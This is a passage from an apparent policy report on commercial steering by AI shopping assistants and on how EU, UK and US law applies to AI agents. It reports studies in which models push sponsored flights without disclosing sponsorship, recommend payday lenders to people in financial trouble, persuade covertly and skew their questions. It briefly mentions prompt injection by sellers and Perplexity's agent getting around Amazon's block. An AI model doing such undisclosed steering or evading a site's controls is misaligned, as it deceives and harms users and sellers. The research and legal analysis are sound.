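The first term, α, is the model's basic inclination towards the sponsor. β measures how much the extra cost, as a share of the user's wealth, makes the model less likely to favour the sponsor, and γ measures how much a bigger commission makes it more likely to. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication on GPT-3.5 Turbo that shows this pattern. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the sponsored share from 10–15% to around 90%, while raising the commission from 1% to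 20% changed it by no more than 7 percentage points. So the model favoured the sponsor on request when the user could pay, without working out how much the site would earn.

In another test, a user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so almost every time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and left out the price in 21%. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights less often than most, but did not disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it mentioned one. Wu and colleagues also prompted ten models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and then asked them to advise someone in serious financial trouble.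 Nine suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

One can object that the models were only following instructions, as a shop assistant does when the manager wants a brand mentioned. Wu and colleagues reply that the prompt left the decision open, so the choice reveals a model's default. The dispute hardly matters for the concentration argument, because either way a sentence or two from the operator redirected most of the models. The test was also limited. Users had only two flights to choose from, which differed almost entirely in price, and the researchers used only prompts, whereas a company could also train a model to favour partners.

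### What users can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight won 46.9% of the time on the open models and 53% on the two from OpenAI. They then added one short request to the end of the user's message and tried four versions:

- Telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the open models' rate to 3.7%.
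- Telling it to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut it to 2.4%.
- Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser cut it only to 20.1%.
- Asking for a neutral comparison table of every flight, and then for the cheapest acceptable one, cut it to 1.0%, a 47-fold reduction. Neither OpenAI model recommended the sponsored flight in any of 200 trials with this request.

Instructions from the operator were less effective at lowering the rate. When Maier and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to tell it to act only for the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. In the original study, the same kind of instruction lowered the rate for many models but raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, often to above 90%.

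The 47-fold figure needs careful interpretation, despite the paper's title. The most effective request asks for a table and tells the model to choose by price, and price was what made the sponsored flight worse. The experiment didn't test the table alone. A user who wants a good hotel or a reliable plumber has no such simple rule to give, and a user who doesn't suspect steering won't add one. The request also doesn't help people who can't shop around. When payday lenders were the sponsors and the user made no protective request, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

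The study also shows that such percentages depend heavily on which model labels the answers. Researchers usually have another model do this, and three labelling models put the share of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 answers at 47%, 65% and 71%. The effect of the users' requests stayed nearly the same whichever model did the labelling. The ranking of the models tested and the direction of the effects are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

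### What persuasion does to people

Flight tests measure what a model recommends, but not whether people follow the recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and methods beforehand. Each participant picked a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers secretly chose one in five books at random to be sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

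| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

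People using the search page did not choose sponsored books significantly more often than the 20% expected by chance. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did exceed chance, but not the search page, by a significant margin. Persuasion by chatbots nearly tripled the sponsored share compared with search, with no significant differences among the five models. Salvi and colleagues found that the best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbots praised the sponsored book effusively in almost every conversation, so this praise could not explain why some conversations succeeded and others failed.

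The law usually addresses paid placement by requiring disclosure. Here, labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. People can notice a book's label without realizing that the doubts the chatbot raises about the other books are part of the same promotion.

The experiment found no measurable loss to the participants. After choosing, each could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that the chatbots would do better. They conclude that persuasion produced real conviction. That is possible, but in every group most people preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, so the measure could not detect much disappointment. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference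 of a few points. All the titles came from lists of readers' favourites, so steering people from one to another may do little harm. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups and barely changed among those who had used search. We can also infer little from a free novel about loans or medical treatment, where a bad choice does far more harm.

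An assistant can steer users through the questions it asks, without recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, and its rival is better on a third feature. If the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, someone who cares most about the third feature will truthfully answer "comfort", and an honest recommender will then suggest the sponsored pair.

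Li tested this on 40 simulated cases. GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate recommender that did not know who the sponsor was chose the product. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product changed none of the choices. Telling it to leave the rival's strength out of its questions raised the sponsored product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%, and left the simulated user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The shoppers and their preferences were invented, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that an audit can miss bias in the questions if it only compares the recommendations with the user's answers. A second model checked a sample of 20 of these conversations and correctly judged every recommendation consistent with what the user had said.

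### Bias that nobody ordered

Agents also favour some products without being asked to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 randomised pages for each kind. Positions, prices, ratings and badges varied independently, so the researchers could measure the effect of each.

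All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised the chance that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it about fivefold, from 4.5%. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped, and similar biases appeared when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preferred row switched from the bottom to the top, so sellers could lose customers because of a software update alone.

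Badges also affected which products the agents chose, but the strongest badge outweighed a place in the top row only with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score and sets its chance of selection at e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all eight products. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) would rise to 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9). The same product would rise to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower its chance to between 8% and 9%.

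Position thus had a large effect on agents, though it had only a small effect on Salvi and colleagues' readers. A marketplace controls both position and badges, so it could steer other companies' agents by giving its own brand the top row and the "Overall Pick" badge, without paying those companies or changing their software. That would be self-preferencing as in Google Shopping, but aimed at software instead of people. Allouah and colleagues did not test this with a marketplace's own brands, and they had no human shoppers for comparison. Their agents also chose from a single page and couldn't open a product's details.

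Sellers can exploit the same habits. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one added 23.6 points. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) plants misleading cues in the weaker options in shopping, recruitment and academic tasks. Even highly capable models could then miss the best option. At the extreme, a seller hides text that the agent treats as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, is mainly a security problem.

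Training seems to make models favour names they have seen often. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. Equal treatment would have given each product about 10% of the recommendations, but none of the models ever recommended an invented brand. A cautious human might also choose the familiar brand, since its name carries information that the specification leaves out, but for a new company with a good product the effect is the same as exclusion.

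AI assistants' preferences can be stable. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) put 207 questions to three assistants and found that in at least half of the topics each had a favourite that made its top five more than 80% of the time, whatever the wording of the question or the type of user. In September 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found less consistent answers in the products that consumers use. The study sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), and to the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, and collected 1,536 answers. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question had 17.8% of their combined products in common, compared with 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews.

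The two findings can both be true, because a favourite may keep its place while the rest of the list changes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, so the real overlap is higher than they reported. But the lists are still so unstable that a single screenshot is almost no evidence of self-preferencing. Results from a programming interface are also a poor substitute for results from the consumer product. ChatGPT's website and its programming interface shared only 12% of their cited web domains when they received the same question a fraction of a second apart.

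The audit found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. People may give more weight to advice phrased this way. The audit did not test whether money influenced the answers. The researchers used logged-out accounts in the Netherlands, so the results do not reflect any personalization based on a user's history.

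### Do models favour their own makers?

The evidence on this kind of self-preferencing is mixed and mostly indirect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the simplest experiment, a model had to attach one of two names to each of a list of good and bad words. GPT-4o, on the ChatGPT website, answered in its own favour 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. The preference vanished when GPT-4o was queried through the programming interface, where it had no system prompt telling it what it was.

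The researchers then told the model that it was ChatGPT, and the preference came back, but when told that it was a rival, the model favoured the rival. The effect extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time with its true identity and 10% of the time when told that it was the competing model. In more realistic tasks, such as rating security software built on one model or another, the preference remained but was usually smaller than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

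*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026) did not find that models prefer their own writing. It reanalyses data on how often five models chose product descriptions and other texts written by each of the five. After subtracting how much all the models liked a given writer's text and how much a given model liked machine-written text in general, the paper reports a remaining premium of 0.019 in share terms for a model's own writing. Of the 120 ways to pair the five choosers with the five writers, 17 produced a premium at least as large, so chance would yield such a result about 14% of the time. The author discloses that they sell measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

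The studies are compatible because they measure different things. Lehr and colleagues showed the models a name and found that their preference followed it. The reanalysis measured preferences for writing style, on which the five models largely agreed. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Agents may therefore all favor sellers who let a model write their listings over sellers who write their own.

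Neither study had a model shop for goods that its maker also sells. Early in 2025 Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues reported that code-writing models favoured services from Google and Amazon, but developers have since replaced the models they tested, and favouring well-known providers is different from favouring a model's own maker. Regulators could still check for the identity result. The preference appeared when a system prompt named the model, as one normally does in consumer assistants, so a test through a programming interface without such a prompt could miss it.

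### Advertising in assistants today

Most large assistants now carry advertising or sell goods, but in a more cautious form than the experiments simulate. Qiu and Mei compiled what each provider had officially stated by May 2026:

| Assistant | Commercial features | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans | Ads do not influence answers |
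| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen from the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries inside the summary | Google's existing ad auctions choose them |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; no paid placement in chats disclosed | Meta may use conversations to target ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
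| Claude | No ads | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

They found no official description of paid advertising inside the Gemini app or Grok. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that OpenAI began testing ads in January 2026 and had extended them to 31 European markets by August. The ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations, they add. Maier and colleagues report that within six weeks the trial was generating revenue at a rate of roughly $100 million a year.

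Qiu and Mei know of no provider that openly sells a place in the text of an answer. ChatGPT's advertisers bid to appear below the answer, in an auction that weighs relevance as well as price. The promotional instructions that Wu and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues gave their models therefore go beyond what providers say they sell. However, researchers have already designed auctions for influence over an answer's wording, and a company that adopted one would find it hard to identify which sentences were advertisements.

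Anthropic has gone furthest in rejecting advertising, but its promise covers only conversations in Claude. A travel site that pays to use the model writes its own system prompt. When Wu and colleagues wrote their own, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight in 28% of trials. Even without ads, an assistant's provider can earn commission on what its users buy.

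## Does gatekeeper law reach the companies that make agents?

The DMA's gatekeeper duties, including its ban on self-preferencing, apply only to services the Commission has named in a designation decision. By 17 July 2026 the Commission had named no AI service, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had no gatekeeper duties, and Google had duties for Android and Google Search but none for Gemini as a separate service.

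A service's size matters under the DMA only if the service fits one of the law's ten kinds of core platform service. Legislators settled that list in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Whether an agent fits one of them depends on how the company builds and sells it.

### An assistant inside a designated service

The easiest case is an AI feature that a gatekeeper adds to a service already designated under the DMA. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, argues that the DMA's definitions don't depend on technology, so such a feature, such as Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, counts as part of the service. The European Commission takes the same approach to Google's AI Overviews. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its review of the DMA, says that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is responsible for making them comply with the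 rules on Google Search. Microsoft has already changed Windows, a designated operating system, so that users can set the Copilot key to open another company's AI service.

A company can put a product inside a designated service without making it part of that service. The Commission treated Facebook Marketplace as separate from Facebook because people use it for a different purpose. Gemini has its own app, which also runs on iPhones, so it looks more like Marketplace than like a feature of Android. Android's designation governs how Google treats rival assistants on the phone (detailed in the July 2026 order), but not what Gemini recommends. The self-preferencing ban would apply through Google Search if an AI Overview favoured Google's own flight search, but it might not apply if the Gemini app did the same.

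### A chatbot that searches the web

Under the DMA, a search engine takes queries on any subject, searches what are in principle all websites, and returns results in any format. Bostoen and Krämer show how this definition could cover an agent. If someone asks an agent to buy the cheapest tickets for the next Shania Twain concert, the request is a query, the agent searches ticket sellers across the web, and the ticket it returns is arguably a result. They call the fit awkward, because agents also do many things that involve no web search. An agent may also simply use another company's search engine, as ChatGPT has used Microsoft's Bing.

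On 31 August 2026, the Commission named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is the EU regulation on illegal content and other risks of online services (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The label is for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of that function, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish reports. None of these duties requires it to treat rivals fairly or open ChatGPT to them.

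The decision still matters for the DMA, because the two laws define a search engine in almost the same words. The Commission called ChatGPT's search function a search engine in August, so it could hardly deny this in a DMA case. But Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the classification covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not its conversational part. An agent that fills in forms or moves money would be even less like a search engine.

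Bostoen and Krämer also think a service can belong to only one category. ByteDance wanted the Commission to designate TikTok as a video-sharing service, but the Commission designated it as a social network, and neither side proposed both. If the same applied to ChatGPT, calling it a search engine would rule out calling it a virtual assistant, a category with different duties. The Commission might avoid the choice by treating ChatGPT's search and its agent as two services, as it did with Facebook and Marketplace.

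### An agent that concludes contracts

Göhsl considers a stand-alone agent that finds a product on a retailer's website and buys it for the user without further involvement, which is the case that matters most for control over choice. He concludes that such an agent falls into none of the categories.

A shopping agent competes most directly with online marketplaces, which the DMA calls online intermediation services. The definition requires, among other things, that the provider have contracts with the businesses that sell through the service. Amazon has such contracts with its sellers, but an agent can buy from any web shop on a customer's behalf, and the only contract is then between the shop and the customer. Bostoen and Krämer agree that agents generally do not meet this requirement.

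The gap is narrower for agents that sell through partners. Göhsl notes that Perplexity's shopping service required retailers to accept its terms, which would satisfy the requirement. The same reasoning could apply to purchases inside ChatGPT from merchants that have agreed to sell there. A provider could then stay outside the category by sending its agent to shops' ordinary websites instead, so whether the law applied would depend on the provider's business model.

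The two analyses disagree about virtual assistants. The DMA defines one as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Göhsl accepts that an agent processes demands but doubts that it gives access to "other services". He relies on the DMA's annex, which explains how to count each service's business users. For a virtual assistant, the annex counts developers who offer an app for the assistant or make an existing app accessible through it. For a browser, it also counts businesses whose websites people visited. Göhsl infers that, for an assistant, only software offered to it counts as a service, and a website does not. He adds that concluding the contract is the last step of what the agent does, not a separate service to which it gives access.

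Bostoen and Krämer think "virtual assistant" is the best category for agents. They think the annex should be fixed because it overlooks businesses that did nothing to invite an agent but whose apps it uses anyway.

Göhsl's reading relies heavily on a rule for counting, and he acknowledges that the DMA otherwise uses "service" very broadly. An agent that books a ride through a taxi app gives access to another service on almost any reading. His argument is stronger for an agent that buys shoes from a shop's own website, because the user gets a pair of shoes. No court has settled the point, and in July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence knew of no European case law specifically on AI agents.

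The choice of category also decides which duties follow:

| Category | What the definition requires | Problem for an agent that buys | Main duties it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online intermediation service | Contracts with the sellers | The agent can buy without one | No self-preferencing; sellers may charge less elsewhere |
| Search engine | Searches of, in principle, all websites | Buying goes beyond searching | No self-preferencing; sharing search data with rivals |
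| Virtual assistant | Access to other services, or control of devices | A shop's website may not count as a service | No self-preferencing; changeable defaults; interoperability |
| Web browser | Software through which users interact with web content | The agent visits the site, not the user | Changeable defaults |

### How soon the Commission could designate ChatGPT

A company that fits a category must also qualify as a gatekeeper. OpenAI would pass the financial test on its market value, since the threshold is €75 billion and investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025. It also has more than enough users, but the presumption of gatekeeper status requires 45 million monthly users in each of the last three financial years. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had passed that number. If 2025 counts as the first year, 2027 will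 be the third, and the presumption could not apply until early 2028. Allowing for notification, a decision and the six-month grace period, OpenAI's duties would begin in late 2028.

How business users are counted depends on the category. A search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites it has indexed, so ChatGPT would easily have the required 10,000 if it were classed as one. As a virtual assistant, it would need 10,000 developers who had made something available through it, and the thousands of shops its agent visited would not count. Companies assess their own numbers first, and by April 2026 none had told the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

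Respondents to the European Commission's consultation asked for the three-year period to be shortened because AI services grow fast. The Commission replied that the thresholds are right and that it can designate a service below them after a market investigation, as it did with Apple's iPadOS in April 2024. If a company's position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission can impose only some of the duties. This option seems to suit fast-growing agent makers, but the Commission has never used it.

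### The Commission's 2026 review

The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026. It opened a general consultation in July 2025 and added one on AI that August. On whether the DMA could deal with AI, it sorted the answers into three groups:

- Many respondents wanted firm enforcement of the existing rules, above all on access to operating systems and to search data. Several also wanted guidance on what the rules mean for AI.
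- A large number wanted to change the law. Some proposed a new category for generative AI, covering both models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that mentions AI. Others wanted companies to have to transfer users' chat histories, or even a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Publishers asked for the self-preferencing ban to mention AI services explicitly.
- A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, urged caution. They argued that competition in AI is strong and that the services are too new to regulate.

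The European Commission sided mostly with the first group and proposed no new category. Its staff described AI as still maturing, with uses that change quickly, but thought it might become the most powerful general-purpose technology yet. They noted that several duties already apply, and that the Commission had opened two specification proceedings against Google in January 2026. One concerned access to Android, and the other concerned the data that Google Search must share with rival search engines, possibly including chatbots that search. The Commission wanted to learn from its open cases before deciding whether it needed more powers, and to use ordinary competition law where the DMA doesn't apply.

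Gatekeeper law works well against the foreclosure of agents, since the firms that can shut agents out of phones and search are already gatekeepers. It does much less to stop agents from shutting out other businesses. The measures the Commission listed concern Windows, Android, Google Search, cloud services and WhatsApp, and none would restrain a stand-alone company whose agent steered its own users.

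The Commission is monitoring whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, and whether to open a market investigation into adding AI services to the list. Adding them would be slow because the Commission cannot change the list itself. After an investigation, it could only propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on. The Parliament had already asked the Commission in January 2024 to consider such an investigation for generative AI.

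### Adapt the categories, open the list, or wait

Bostoen and Krämer call the DMA "surprisingly ready" for agents but propose changing it in stages. The Commission should first amend the annex to count businesses whose services an agent uses uninvited. It can do this by a delegated act, which it adopts on its own under powers that legislators have given it. Legislators should then extend two duties to virtual assistants. Large assistants would have to share query and click data with rivals, as search engines do, and gatekeepers could not force businesses to integrate a particular assistant. Bostoen and Krämer expect that the definition of a virtual assistant will eventually need rewriting, because agents may start to act on needs they infer, without any "demand, task or question" from the user. A new definition would also give the inclusion of AI more political legitimacy than a broad reading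 of the existing one.

Göhsl thinks that repairs of this kind would leave the next new service outside the law again. He proposes keeping the list and adding a general definition that covers any service that connects businesses with end users and can affect the actions of a significant number of either. The Commission would still have to prove that the provider was a gatekeeper, which he considers enough protection against overreach.

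Göhsl would instead let the Commission extend the list by delegated act. EU law allows such acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of legislation, and some lawyers believe that the list of services is essential. Göhsl replies that the Commission considered this power in 2020 and dropped it because of legal uncertainty for companies. He also cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission add uses to its list of high-risk AI. He argues that if thousands of organisations can live with that uncertainty, a few of the world's largest companies can too.

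The comparison with the AI Act is weaker than Göhsl suggests. Under that act, the Commission can add a use only within eight areas that legislators chose, and only if it is at least as risky as those already listed. A power to add any kind of digital service would be wider. Göhsl's most modest proposal is closer to the AI Act because it would let the Commission only amend existing definitions. The Commission could then delete the requirement of contracts with sellers, so that agents that buy could count as intermediation services. All his proposals require a change to the DMA first, so for today's agents they would be no quicker than adding "AI agent" to the DMA's list.

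The International Center for Law & Economics argues for restraint because legal categories age quickly. Legislators wrote "virtual assistant" with Alexa and Siri in mind, and a category written for today's agents could look just as dated in four years. The center's comments to the French inquiry illustrate the difficulty. They describe ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as primarily reactive systems that respond to prompts, although the companies behind them also offer agents that act. The argument is stronger against a narrow new category than against Göhsl's general definition, which mentions no technology. The center's broader argument for waiting is that users move quickly between assistants. That argument would weaken if the movement slowed, but a designation might still be years away at that point.

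### The French opinion

The French authority opened its inquiry into AI agents on its own initiative in January 2026. It heard from Google, OpenAI and several online businesses, and adopted its opinion on 17 July. The opinion is advisory and does not rule on whether any company broke the law. It also does not cover the relationship between agents and search engines, the point on which the Commission classified ChatGPT six weeks later.

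The Autorité de la concurrence first recommends applying existing law fully, including the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act and data protection law, according to *AI agents*, a summary of its opinion. If an innovation calls for more, the authority prefers guidelines, or talks with the industry modelled on the DMA's specification procedure, because they are quicker than legislation. It says any new rules should come from the EU, not France. Most of those it consulted also wanted a stable set of rules.

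The authority is more ambitious about the companies that supply agent makers. Many agent makers rent models through marketplaces run by cloud companies. Amazon's Bedrock offers more than 100 models and Google's Model Garden more than 200. Of the five marketplaces the authority compared in June 2026, only Google's carried Gemini 3, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft all carried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The authority wants the Commission to consider designating such marketplaces as core platform services. If the Commission does so, the authority wants it to guarantee agent makers and model developers access and fair visibility there. These guarantees would help small agent makers even if no agent became a gatekeeper.

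The authority also asks competition enforcers to watch the stakes that large technology companies take in rival agent makers, whether users can in practice replace a built-in agent, and the criteria agents use to rank and recommend services. It urges companies to let users move to another agent without losing much information or functionality. Companies face no penalty for refusing, so a provider that profits from lock-in can ignore the request unless an authority turns to a binding law.

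### The United Kingdom and the United States

British law can reach any digital activity linked to the UK, whereas the EU's Digital Markets Act covers only listed services. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company is above a turnover threshold and has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The CMA can then write conduct requirements for that company. A company whose agent concludes contracts could qualify even if the agent does not resemble a marketplace or a search engine, but the CMA would have to show market power, which the European Commission does not have to do under the EU act.

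The CMA also has to decide which products an activity covers. In October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status in general search. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, but left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep that choice under review. So far this resembles the EU's position, although the CMA could change it without new legislation.

In the United States, a court has restricted how Google distributes its assistants. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He did not find that Google dominated the market for assistants, but he included Gemini to keep Google from winning that market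 with the kind of contracts that had protected its search engine. The remedy therefore covered an assistant before it had become a gatekeeper, which the DMA's presumption cannot do, but it binds only Google. It does not stop OpenAI from signing the kind of exclusive contract for ChatGPT that Google cannot sign for Gemini.

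## When platforms shut out users' agents

Under Article 6(7) of the DMA, a gatekeeper must share the features of its operating system or virtual assistant with other firms. The duty does not cover marketplaces or messaging apps, so companies and regulators have relied on older laws in disputes over agents there. In the United States, Amazon used a 1986 anti-hacking law to try to keep out an agent that its own customers had sent. In the EU, the Commission used Article 102, which bans abuse of a dominant position, to make Meta let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp.

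### Who acts when an agent logs in

Suppose a customer tells an agent to reorder printer ink from an online shop that bans agents. Using her logged-in account, the agent finds the ink among her past orders and pays with her saved card. She gave the instruction and holds the account, but the agent clicked the buttons, and the company behind it chose which ones. Whether the visitor had the shop's permission depends on whether the visitor was the customer, whom the shop had invited, or the company, which it had told to stay away.

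The relevant American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. It also lets the owner sue if the intrusion caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Two earlier rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had consented. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court held that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not access "without authorization", because a public page has no barrier to get past. A shopping agent uses both kinds of access, since it reads public product pages and checks out inside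 a password-protected account.

### Amazon's refusal

Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, had already quarrelled with Amazon over an earlier product. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran itself, which made returns difficult. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

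In July 2025 Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. Comet uses the customer's own Amazon account. At first only subscribers paying $200 a month could use the browser, but it became free in October.

Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A browser usually identifies itself to a website by sending a line of text called the user-agent string. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not distinguish the Assistant from a person shopping with Chrome. In August 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet by technical means. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

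The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that an identifying string would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Perplexity therefore had to choose between losing access to the largest online shop and passing its agent off as a human visitor. Better technical standards for identifying agents would not remove that choice, since a site could still block every agent it recognised. In the letter, Kaba demanded that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided about agents.

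### The suit and the March 2026 injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity in California on 4 November 2025 over its Comet browser, under the CFAA and a similar state law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She thought the question was close but found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Under *Power Ventures*, the user's permission could not override Amazon's refusal. Amazon met the CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold with the hours its staff spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

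The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. She refused, noting that Comet could still use the rest of the web. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it for the length of the appeal.

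### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026, a panel of three judges set the injunction aside. Their opinion, written by Judge Milan Smith, depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which is part of the browser, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
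4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never exchange data with Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company. They took "access" to mean entering a system, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant had not accessed it either, because however advanced it was, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). It was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the tool's help.

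Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive, since they directed the Assistant inside password-protected areas. The judges held that the user was still the person responsible for the access. This is the most contestable part of their reasoning, because California's law defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes it, and Perplexity's servers choose each click. The holding is natural when someone asks for a particular ink cartridge, but less so when the instruction is only "get the groceries", because the law then treats the user as the visitor although the provider controls most of what happens in the shop.

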